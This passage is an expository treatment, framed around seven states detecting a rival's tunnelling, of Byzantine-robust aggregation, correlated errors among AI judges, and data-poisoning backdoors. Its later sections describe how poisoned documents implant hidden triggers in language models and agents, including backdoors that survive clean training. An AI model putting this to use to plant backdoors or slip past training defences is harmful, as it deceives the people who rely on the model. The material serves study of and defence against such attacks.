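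Seven copies of a reading form a simple code. A valid message repeats the same number seven times, so two different valid messages differ in all seven places and the distance d is 7. The states can detect up to six false copies, because even one true copy will differ from the false ones, but they can correct at most three. More generally, a system that is at most θ-sparse observable has a distance of θ + 1, so the states can detect up to θ false sensors and correct fewer than (θ + 1)/2. With four satellites and three seismometers, θ is 3, so they can detect up to three false sensors but correct only one.

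If one station reports 50 and six report 750, either the one report or the other six could be false, so C could cast doubt on a true finding just by contradicting it.

Identifying the false stations takes as much redundancy as recovering the true count despite them. If the states know the true count, they can see which stations reported something else, and if they know which stations are false, they can discard those and use the others. Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019) explain in *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* that the two tasks have equivalent conditions in linear systems, even when an attacker also falsifies some of the control commands.

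The states can decide how to use their redundancy by setting how many reports must match before they accept a count. If too few match, they issue no finding and investigate further.

| Matching reports required | Most liars that cannot block a true finding | Fewest liars that can force a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 |

Requiring six seems sensible for a finding that would lead to sanctions, while four may be enough to justify a closer look.

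### Only three stations in range

Suppose the tremors are so weak that only B, C and D can detect them, and the other four stations record zero. The median of all seven counts is then zero, even if nobody has lied.

They should leave out the four stations that could not have detected the tremors, but that reduces n from seven to three. A median of three tolerates one liar. Mao and colleagues' condition for a fast solution gives the same limit, since it requires at least 2s + 1 sensors to observe each separate part of the system when s sensors may be false. C and one accomplice, B or D, could therefore hide the digging. Two liars among seven members are within both the one-third and the one-half limits, but they are a majority of the three stations that could have detected the tremors.

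The states also need to agree in advance which stations count, based on each station's distance and sensitivity. Otherwise F could claim to have detected the tremors and give the liars another vote.

### Honest stations that share a fault

Four of the seven states may have bought the same model of seismometer, whose software discards weak tremors and counts only 5 of the 50. The median report is then 5, even if every member is honest. The one-half limit applies to all false reports, whatever their cause. If only three states had the faulty model, a single liar could supply the fourth false report.

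Shared faults are often partial. Similar instruments or software may make the stations' errors tend in the same direction without making them identical. The correlation ρ between two stations' errors is 0 if they have no linear relation and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. For n reports with errors of similar size and an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the effective number of independent reports is

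n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For seven reports with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 7/4, or 1.75. The average of the seven is therefore only as precise as an average of 1.75 independent reports. If each station is typically wrong by 10 tremors, the average of seven independent stations is typically wrong by about 3.8, but with this correlation the error is about 7.6. Adding more stations of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number stays below 1/ρ, which is 2 here, however large n becomes.

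The seven might try to avoid shared faults by having each state analyse the recordings with a different AI model, but studies of language models suggest that this would help less than they hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Ten judgments per question from five weaker open models had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Strong models from different companies shared their errors about as much as strong models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers.

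For the same reason, unanimity is weaker evidence than it appears. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine older models on whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on nearly every question. These tasks are very different from reading seismograms, so the exact correlations may not carry over. Still,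 the seven would probably gain more from a different kind of evidence, such as satellite images, than from another model reading the same recording.

Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. Errors can concentrate in a small group of judges, which may lower the average correlation while making the majority less reliable. Estimating ρ also requires some cases with known answers, and a dishonest member could report honestly on those.

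### Members that collude

Collusion does not lower the one-half limit, because the two-worlds argument already covers liars who coordinate. Mao and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker knows everything about the system and that all false sensors cooperate. It still takes four colluding states to break the median of seven reports.

But if D, E, F and G belong to an alliance, one decision by its leading member may produce four matching false reports. Counting members then overstates how many separate decisions to lie the system can withstand.

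A higher effective number does not always mean the median is safer. Suppose the four allies always make the same error while A, B and C err independently. Of the 21 pairs of stations, six have a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is about 0.29 and the effective number is 2.6. That is higher than the 1.75 for seven moderately correlated stations, which might all be honest. But the four allies are a majority, so they control the median completely.

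### When most of the reports are false

The two-worlds argument shows that the states cannot always pick the right answer when half or more of the reports are false, but they may still be able to narrow it down. If at least three of the seven stations are honest, the states can look for groups of three or more stations whose counts nearly match. Seven stations can form at most two separate groups of that size. If three stations report 46, 48 and 49 and the other four all report 751, the candidates are about 48 and 751.

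This approach is called list-decodable learning, and Charikar and colleagues extend it to large data sets in which each record may contain many numbers. False records that resemble the honest ones can move the average only slightly. If they differ a lot, they form a separate cluster, which the algorithm can treat as another candidate.

Their guarantee for estimating an average is as follows. Suppose there are n records of d numbers each, and a fraction α of them is honest. The honest records are independent draws from one distribution, whose standard deviation is at most σ in every direction. The others may be anything, and the liars may see the honest records before choosing them. If n is at least d/α, the algorithm returns a list whose length is at most a constant times 1/α, and at least one candidate is within a constant times

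σ √(log(2/α) / α)

of the true average. This holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of honest records grows. If α is at least 0.51, one candidate is enough.

A more detailed version of the theorem limits the list to 1/((1 − ε)α) candidates, rounded down, where ε can be any positive number up to one half. A smaller ε can shorten the list but weakens the accuracy guarantee. If 30 per cent of the records are honest and ε is 0.1, there are at most three candidates. The constants in the error bound are unspecified, so the bound is of little use for seven tremor counts and more relevant to thousands of pooled recordings.

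*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains that the error must often grow without limit as the honest share approaches zero. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that a longer list can compensate when the honest data follows a bell curve of known spread. One candidate can then be as close to the truth as desired, although the list may become enormous.

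A list of two candidates is useless if the question is whether C is digging, since "yes" and "no" were already the only possible answers. The states then need reference data they can trust independently of the member they are checking, such as an inspector's own count at the mountain. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model. They expect that choosing among m candidates takes a number of verified records proportional to log m, so eight candidates would need about three times as many as two. The verified records must come from the same distribution as the honest ones, so an inspector's count from a week when C had stopped digging would not qualify.

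*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies a similar problem, in which many people rate many items and most of the raters may be dishonest and colluding. Without outside checks, the liars could copy the honest raters' pattern of scores but shuffle the items, so that bad items received the scores of good ones. The organiser therefore rates a few randomly chosen items after everyone else has finished. The number of checks needed depends on the accuracy required and the share of good items, and only slightly on the share of honest raters. It does not grow with the number of raters or items.

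If the states were ranking hundreds of districts by how suspicious they looked, they could do the same by inspecting a few at random after all the rankings were in, since a dishonest state would not know in advance where it had to be truthful. But Steinhardt and colleagues assume that honest raters make independent errors. If the honest states all used the same faulty seismometer, every ranking might be wrong, and the states could learn this from the inspections without finding out which district had the plant.

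## Training a joint model on data from every member

The seven states had to train the model before it could raise an alarm over C's mountain. They may not want to share raw seismometer recordings, which could reveal military sites as well as tunnels. Federated learning lets them train the model without sharing the recordings. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for data stored on people's phones. A server sends every member the current model. Each member uses its own data to calculate changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, that would reduce its errors. The member sends back only these changes, called an update. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, adjusts the model and starts another round.

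*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the server is reliable, and suggests replicating it on several machines so that the system does not depend on a single one. To do this, the seven states could use Byzantine agreement to settle on one list of updates, and each could then apply the same aggregation rule to it.

### How one member controls the average

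Suppose the model has only two parameters, and the six states other than C honestly send these updates.

| State | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| D | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| E | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| F | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| G | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Sum | 6.0 | 12.0 |

C wants the model to move in the opposite direction, by −1 and −2. For the seven updates to average −1 on the first parameter, they must sum to −7. The other six sum to 6, so C sends −7 − 6 = −13. On the second parameter, the other six sum to 12, so C sends −14 − 12 = −26.

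Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single dishonest member can make any weighted sum of the updates equal whatever it chooses, as long as its own weight is not zero. They assume that the member knows the other updates, but a good guess works nearly as well. If C misjudges the sum of the others by 0.7, the average misses C's target by only 0.1. Many systems also give more weight to members with more data, so C could gain influence by exaggerating how many recordings it has.

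### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The coordinate-wise median applies the ordinary median to each parameter separately. The server sorts the seven values for the first parameter, keeps the fourth, and does the same for the second. With C's false update included, the result is (1.0, 2.0).

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean uses more of the data. To withstand f dishonest members, the server follows three steps for each parameter:

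1. Sort the n values.
2. Delete the f largest and the f smallest.
3. Average the n − 2f that remain.

If the states prepare for two liars, the server deletes the two lowest values for the first parameter (−13 and 0.8) and the two highest (1.1 and 1.2), then averages the remaining 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 to get 0.97. The same method gives 1.97 for the second parameter. If the seven states prepare for three liars (f = 3), only the middle value remains, so the trimmed mean is the median.

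Both rules treat each parameter on its own, and their result may be an update that nobody sent. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, looks at whole updates and selects one of them:

1. For each member, measure the squared distance from its update to each of the others.
2. Add up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances to get the member's score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score and ignore the rest.

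With f set to two, each score is the sum of the three smallest distances. A and G, which sent the same update, both score 0.04, while C scores more than 2,900. Krum therefore selects (1.0, 2.0).

Two liars can defeat the seemingly simpler rule of choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose the model has one parameter, five honest states send 1, E sends 91 and C sends 16. The average of all seven is 16, and the total squared distance is always smallest at the average. C's total is 6,750 and each honest state's is 8,325, so the server selects C's update. E has given up its own chance of selection to move the average to C's update. Krum avoids this by leaving the most distant updates out of each score. Each honest state's three nearest neighbours are at distance zero, so its score is zero, while C's is 675.

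The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean can withstand liars as long as they make up less than half the members, so up to three of the seven. Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of liars and n the number of members, which allows only two. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) both analyse versions of Krum that leave the f most distant updates out of each score instead of f + 1, and prove that these work whenever f < n/2, which raises the limit to three.

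Krum uses only one update and discards the rest, so practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates with the lowest scores. The 2022 paper proved a guarantee for a modified version of Multi-Krum. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof that Multi-Krum itself is robust.

### What it means to withstand a liar

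A robust rule approximates the average of the honest updates, with an error limited in proportion to how much those updates differ from one another. Researchers call a rule (f, κ)-robust if, for every group of n − f members, the squared distance between the rule's result and the average of the group's updates is at most κ times the average squared distance of those updates from their average. The condition covers every such group because it is not known which members are honest.

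*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) collects the values of κ that researchers have proved for each rule. The values for seven members are as follows.

| Liars | Median | Trimmed mean | Adapted Krum | Best that any rule could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 6.7 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 64 | 72 | 24 | 3 |

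These guarantees are upper bounds, and the actual errors may be much smaller. The median and the trimmed mean are the same rule when three of seven members lie, so the bound of 72 is looser than necessary. All these rules withstand three liars among seven members, but the guarantee is still far weaker with three liars than with one.

The original Krum proof also requires honest updates to be accurate. With seven members, two of them liars, the typical distance between an honest update and the correct one must be less than about 14 per cent of the correct update's length. Members can reduce this distance by using more recordings for each update. But the correct update shrinks as the model approaches its best setting, so the condition becomes harder to meet late in training.

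More data helps in another way too. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, study members that each hold k independent examples from one common distribution. If a fraction α of the n members is dishonest, then for a standard class of well-behaved loss functions no method can guarantee an error smaller than roughly

α/√k + 1/√(kn),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The trimmed mean achieves this rate, and the median does too if k is at least about as large as n. Adding honest and dishonest members in the same proportion reduces only the second term, because the liars' share stays the same. If every state collects four times as many recordings, both terms halve.

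### Honest members that look like liars

The seven states' recordings do not all come from the same distribution. Suppose D is volcanic, G has hundreds of quarries, and F is the only state that has ever dug through granite. Only F's update will push the model to recognise tunnelling in granite, so F's honest update will look false to a rule that looks for outliers. The trimmed mean may delete F's values, and Krum will probably select another state's update. In either case, the model would not learn what tunnelling in granite sounds like. If C's mountain is granite, C benefits without having to supply false data.

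A lying state can also hide among the differences between honest states' data. When the honest states have similar data, their updates differ only because of random noise, which the states can average away over several rounds. Differences caused by geology remain after averaging. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues point out in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) that no useful guarantee is possible unless there is a limit on how much the honest members differ.

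They measure the difference with gradients. A member's gradient is a list of numbers that gives the direction in which its own error would rise fastest, so the member wants the model to move the opposite way. For a model with parameters θ, let gᵢ(θ) be the gradient of honest member i, and let ḡ(θ) be the average over the n − f honest members. These members satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every θ,

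1/(n − f) × Σ ‖gᵢ(θ) − ḡ(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖ḡ(θ)‖²,

where the sum runs over the honest members and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers. The left side measures how much the honest members disagree. G limits the disagreement that remains at the best joint model, where the average gradient is zero. B limits how fast the disagreement may grow as the model moves away from that point.

Earlier theory usually set B to zero, which excludes even simple problems. Suppose one member's gradient is θ and another's is always 0. Their average is θ/2, and each is θ/2 away from it, so their disagreement is θ²/4. This grows without limit as θ grows, so no fixed G can bound it when B is zero. But it always equals the square of the average gradient, so G = 0 and B = 1 describe it exactly.

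### Why the limit falls below one half

Suppose the seven states are setting one parameter θ and up to two may be lying. A and B send updates that pull θ towards some value z, while F and G send updates that pull it towards 0 with equal strength. C, D and E send updates of zero because nothing in their recordings depends on θ.

The best value for the five honest states is z if F and G are the liars, and 0 if A and B are. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so its answer must be wrong by at least half of z in one of them.

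With identical data this could not happen, because the five honest states would all pull the same way. The question is how much difference B allows. If F and G are lying, two of the honest states have some gradient g and the other three have 0. Their average is 2g/5. The average squared distance from it is

(2 × (3g/5)² + 3 × (2g/5)²) / 5 = 6g²/25,

while the square of the average is 4g²/25. The disagreement is therefore 1.5 times the squared average. If B² is 1.5 or more, the definition allows this however large g is, so z can be as large as we like and the error has no limit.

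With f liars among n members, the same calculation gives a ratio of (n − 2f)/f, or n/f − 2. Training can therefore fail completely if B² is at least n/f − 2. Rearranging this gives the breakdown point of Allouah and colleagues. No method can guarantee a bounded error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

For the seven states, the limit is as follows.

| B | Dishonest share must be below | Most liars among seven |
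|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 |

If B reaches √5, about 2.24, the seven members cannot safely tolerate even one liar. Signatures would not raise the one-third figure in the table, which is unrelated to the one-third limit for agreeing on a record.

Below the breakdown point an error still remains, and further training will not remove it. Allouah and colleagues prove that, for the same class of well-behaved problems, the guaranteed error cannot be less than

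G²/(8μ) × f / (n − (2 + B²)f),

where μ measures how sharply the honest members' average error rises around its lowest point. With seven members and B = 1, the last fraction is 1/4 for one liar and 2 for two, so the second liar makes this minimum eight times as large.

Existing rules may not reach the limit either. Allouah and colleagues' guarantee applies to a rule only if κB² < 1. For one liar among seven, the trimmed mean's proved κ is 1.44, so B must be below about 0.83. At B = 1, the limit in the table is two liars, but this proof does not cover even one. The trimmed mean might still work in practice, since its true κ may be lower than the proved value.

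In one of Allouah and colleagues' experiments, ten honest members learned to recognise handwritten digits, and each had images of only one digit. Between one and nine liars also took part and reversed their updates. The server first replaced each update with an average of its nearest neighbours, then applied the median, the trimmed mean, Krum or a fourth robust rule. All four rules failed once more than a quarter of the members were liars. In an easier prediction task with seven honest members and three liars, training succeeded even though each honest member had only one data point, different from everyone else's. How much the differences between members matter therefore depends on the task.

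The seven states would struggle to find out which case they were in, because B describes the honest members' gradients and nobody knows which members are honest. Allouah and colleagues could only approximate G and B even in their own experiments, where they knew who was lying.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) presents FedLAW, a method meant to keep more of the unusual honest data. Most defences give equal weight to every member they retain, which can leave some kinds of example underrepresented. FedLAW instead learns a weight for each member along with the model. It favours members whose updates reduce the weighted error that the members report, caps each weight, and sets some weights to zero. It was tested with 200 members whose data differed moderately or greatly. When 40 per cent of the members mislabelled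 their images and the data differed moderately, FedLAW classified 70.5 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 62.2 per cent for the best alternative. But its main proof requires at least 2f + 2 members to tolerate f liars, so a group of seven can include at most two, and its error bound still grows as the honest members' data diverges.

### False data and invented updates

C did not compute its update of (−13, −26) from any recordings. A member that only poisons its data has less control over the update it sends. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* measures how much this matters by comparing the stability of training under the two attacks. A training method is stable if replacing one honest example barely changes the model's error on any example. An unstable method may fit the training recordings well but misjudge new tremors.

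For convex loss functions, which have no misleading low points, the paper shows how much instability f liars can add under a near-optimal robust rule. The rule averages the n − f updates that are most consistent with one another. Ignoring constants, poisoners add

f / (n − f).

Members that send arbitrary updates can add at least

√(f / (n − 2f))

if they make up a third or more of the group. With three liars among seven, the first formula gives 0.75 and the second 1.73. For the error on new data, the ratio between the worst cases grows at least in proportion to (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)). This expression equals 2 when a third of the members are dishonest and exceeds half the square root of n as their share approaches one half.

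A dishonest member that can send any update it chooses can watch the other members' messages and change its behaviour during training. It can also place its update just close enough to the honest ones for the rule that combines the updates to accept it. A member that can only poison its training data has to choose that data before training starts, and the loss function still limits its updates.

The paper tests this with a simulation of 15 members, each holding one example, with one to seven of them dishonest. The model has a single parameter and trains for five rounds. The honest data and the attacks are the worst cases from the proofs. Under poisoning, the measured error closely matched the theoretical maximum. Arbitrary updates caused a much larger error for every number of dishonest members tested, including fewer than five, where the paper does not prove a wider gap. The simulation confirms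 the mathematics but cannot show how large the gap would be for a real seismic model.

The advantage also applies only to new data. Earlier work found that, in the worst case, the two kinds of liar can raise the error on the honest members' training data by similar amounts.

Cryptography can prevent a member from making up its updates, so that it can cheat only by falsifying its training data. A zero-knowledge proof lets a member show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. C could be required to prove that it calculated each update correctly from recordings it had committed to before training. That would rule out (−13, −26) if no permitted recordings could produce it, but C could still label its tunnelling as quarry blasting and prove that it had used those labels correctly.

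### What happens as the dishonest share rises

Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, simulated 20 institutions training a model to detect rare cases such as fraud. The data consisted of 12,000 synthetic examples, about 30 per cent of which belonged to the class of interest. Its distribution varied between institutions. Each dishonest member calculated its honest update, then reversed and doubled it. The trimmed mean discarded the highest 30 per cent and the lowest 30 per cent of the values.

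With no dishonest members, the model was right 84 per cent of the time. Accuracy stayed near that level with both the plain average and the trimmed mean until about 20 per cent of the members were dishonest. When 35 per cent were dishonest, accuracy with the plain average had fallen to 32 per cent. Accuracy with the trimmed mean fell more slowly until the dishonest share approached 30 per cent, when the method stopped protecting the model. At 35 per cent, there were seven dishonest members, but the trimmed mean deleted only six values from each end.

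The plain average survived this test because the attack was much weaker than C's. The result does not show that averaging is safe, since one member can still control the average completely. If a fraction a of the members sends −2 times the honest update, the average is (1 − 3a) times the honest update. When a is 20 per cent, the average still points in the right direction, but it is 40 per cent of its proper size. It reverses only when a is above one third.

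Accuracy can also understate the damage. With 25 per cent of the members dishonest, the model trained with the plain average was right 67.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a model that always answered "no". Its F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the rare cases without many false alarms, was 0.03. The model trained with the trimmed mean scored 0.39, and a model trained without dishonest members scored 0.72. The F1 score matters more than accuracy to states looking for rare tunnels, and it fell by nearly half even with the trimmed mean.

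Nayak also had members add random noise to their updates to protect their privacy. This cut the trimmed mean's F1 score from 0.39 to 0.12, because noise makes honest updates harder to distinguish from false ones. States that want to conceal their recordings this way would have to accept weaker protection against false data.

### Guessing the number of liars

The trimmed mean and Krum both need a value of f in advance. If the states guess too low, false updates remain after trimming. If they guess too high, they discard honest data. Chen and colleagues prove that a guess below the true number can make the error unlimited. For a guess f̂ that is at least the true number f, the smallest κ that any rule can guarantee is proportional to

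f̂ / (n − f − f̂).

When one of seven states is lying, this is 0.2 if they guess one liar, 0.5 if they guess two and 1 if they guess three.

Chen and colleagues also trained an image classifier with 16 members, using the trimmed mean. They compared training with no dishonest members to training with four who sent random numbers. The table shows the percentage of test images that the model classified correctly. There were ten classes, so random guessing would score 10 per cent.

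| Guessed number of liars | No liars, similar data | No liars, very different data | Four liars, similar data | Four liars, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

When the members had similar data, preparing for seven liars lowered the model's performance by less than three percentage points even if everyone was honest. Preparing for three liars when there were four lowered it by about 50 points, so members with similar data should clearly overestimate the number of liars. When the members had very different data, preparing for seven liars lowered performance by 22 points if everyone was honest, because the rule discarded honest updates that the model needed. Underestimating the number of liars was still worse.

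If the seven states guessed that three members were dishonest, they would not underestimate any dishonest minority. Guessing two may be a better compromise if their recordings differ as much as their geology, but it would leave them exposed to a third liar.

### The limit applies in every round

All these limits apply to the members that send an update in a given round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) studies what happens when members come and go, as satellites do when they pass in and out of range. Dishonest members may exceed the limit among those present in a round even if their share of the whole group is within it.

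Suppose two of the seven states are liars and three states, chosen at random, take part in each round. Five of the 35 possible groups of three contain both liars, so the liars have a majority in one round out of seven on average, although they are a minority of the members. If the rounds are independent, the chance that they have a majority at least once in ten rounds is 1 − (6/7)¹⁰, or about 79 per cent.

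Liars can improve these odds by choosing when to take part. If each of the five honest states joins 40 per cent of rounds and the two liars join all of them, a round has on average two honest states and two liars. The liars could also join only the rounds with few other members and send false updates then.

A dishonest majority in one round does not necessarily ruin the model. The damage depends on what the dishonest members send and on whether later rounds correct it. Maric and Abbas analyse how often the conditions for safety fail, but do not test how much harm follows.

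Their main remedy is to require a minimum number of members and postpone the round if fewer take part. The original Krum needs at least 2f + 3 members, where f is the number of liars, so with two liars all seven states must be present. Any one of them could then stop the training by staying away. The coordinate-wise median needs only five, so two states can be absent. The server should also adjust the trimming to the number present, because deleting two values from each end leaves nothing when only four states report.

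### Training with a dishonest majority

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method works even when 90 per cent of the members are dishonest. This does not contradict the one-half limit, because the method gives the server evidence that does not come from the members.

The server starts with a small set of examples it knows are correct. It trains some models honestly on these examples and others using known attacks, then trains a detector to tell the two groups apart. During the real training, every member must train on the server's examples as well as its own data. The server checks how confidently each returned model classifies those examples. If a member has reversed its update or replaced it with random numbers, its model will usually be less confident, and the server excludes it from that round.

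Jiang and colleagues tested FedGuard with 30 members, 90 per cent of them dishonest, using seven kinds of attack at once. The server's trusted examples made up 0.01 per cent of the data. When the members had very different data, FedGuard classified 92.9 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 97.3 per cent for plain averaging with no dishonest members. On traffic signs, FedGuard scored 87.3 per cent and plain averaging with no dishonest members scored 99.2 per cent. The coordinate-wise median scored 64.0 per cent on the digits and 0.3 per cent on the signs.

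The method needs a server that everyone trusts, a clean set of examples, and attacks similar enough to those the server used to train its detector. The seven states have no such server unless they create an inspectorate, and they would have to agree on which old recordings had correct labels. C might also get around the check by training properly on the server's recordings, so that its model classified them with confidence, and mislabeling only its own tunnels. The test used seven standard attacks designed by other researchers, so the results do not show whether FedGuard would catch a member that had prepared specifically to pass it.

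## When a few poisoned examples are enough

C wants the shared model to miss C's tunnels and stay accurate on everything else. C could achieve this with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trained model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger.

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish two measures of a poisoning attack in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. The success rate is how often the trigger produces the behaviour the attacker chose, and clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that performance tests reveal a general loss of ability fairly easily.

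Suppose C uses the same make of ventilation fan at all its tunnelling sites, and the fan's hum shows up in seismic recordings. No other state uses that fan. When the seven states pool their old recordings, C labels its tunnelling as quarry blasting, and the model learns to classify recordings with the hum as blasting. The others then test the model on 10,000 old recordings, 20 of which contain the hum. Getting all 20 wrong would lower its measured accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. If C supplied the labels for those 20, measured accuracy would not fall, because the test would count the wrong answers as right.

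Many attackers have to insert their trigger into the input, for example by adding an odd word to a text, but C does not need to because its fans supply the trigger whenever C digs.

### 250 documents

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share is what matters. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally get more training data, so the largest received 260 billion tokens (word fragments), more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make a model produce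 gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500. Because the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more clean data, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035 per cent for the smallest model. The attack was no weaker on the larger model, even though the poison was more than 20 times as dilute.

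The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an already trained model to a task. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the whole data set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

One likely reason is that clean documents do not contain the trigger, so they never counteract what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any remaining dilution.

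If seven members had supplied the largest model's data in equal parts, each would have contributed about 37 billion tokens, or 22 million documents of the length used in the study. If one member had poisoned 250 of its documents, that would have been one in every 88,000. The seven states' pool is much smaller. If each state supplied 20,000 labelled recordings, 250 false ones would be 1.25 per cent of C's contribution and 0.18 per cent of the total. Robust aggregation might not help, because C's update from such data could look almost the same as an honest one.

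The study tested simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, partly because they are easy to measure. A subtler behaviour may need more poisoned examples. All the models processed text, so the number needed for a seismic model is unknown. Souly and colleagues also left open whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant. In their small trials, further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, and a simulated form of safety training largely removed it.

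Hu, Hu and colleagues have since shown, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), that some backdoors do survive. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial training data for models of up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer. When the trigger was a piece of text that occurs naturally on the target's computers, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant, the figure was 10.5 per cent. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability. The attack still worked occasionally when only one token in 200,000 was poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens in total. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. C's fan resembles the more effective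 trigger because it occurs naturally where C wants the model to fail.

### Where the number matters and where the share does

How many poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the behaviour they want to implant. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) studies a backdoor that makes a model comply with unsafe requests, and *SilentCall* (2026) studies one that makes an agent secretly use a software tool.

| Study | Hidden behaviour | Poisoned examples needed | Size of the data |
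|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, initial training | Gibberish | More than 100, at most 250 | Up to 260 billion tokens |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Answering in German | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Complying with unsafe requests | About 50 | 1,000 to 10,000 examples |
| *SilentCall* | Secret use of a tool | About 750 to 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 clean examples, plus the poison |

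The highest figure is about 20 times the lowest, but a larger supply of clean data did not protect the model in any of these experiments.

The share of poisoned examples does matter for some attacks. In experiments reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples, mixing correct and incorrect answers. The model began to misbehave on unrelated questions only once the incorrect share reached a threshold between 25 and 75 per cent. The misbehaviour was not tied to a trigger, so every correct example pulled the model back towards good behaviour. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the percentage also determined how well they could give a model a hidden liking for a person or an institution. In their tests, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, both 40 per cent.

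C's attack therefore depends on nobody else having recordings of the fan. If B had used the same fan and labelled its tunnelling correctly, B's recordings would contradict C's, and the balance between the two would matter. As long as the honest data lacks the trigger, the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than the fraction of data or members behind them, so one dishonest state could supply enough in a group of seven or seventy.

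### Honest data can strengthen the poison

Clean data can even make a backdoor work better. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a language model only on 5,000 poisoned examples designed to make it answer in German whenever the user was called Michael, and it never did so. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, with other names or none, the model answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and everyone else in English. Without clean data, longer training had no effect, and 20 times as much poison raised the rate to 4 per cent at most.

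Their proposed explanation also fits C's recordings. Digging and the hum always occur together in those recordings, so the model could learn to associate either one with the label "quarry blasting". But the model also trains on honest, correctly labelled recordings of tunnelling without the hum. From these it learns that digging does not indicate blasting, which leaves the hum as the feature that predicts C's labels.

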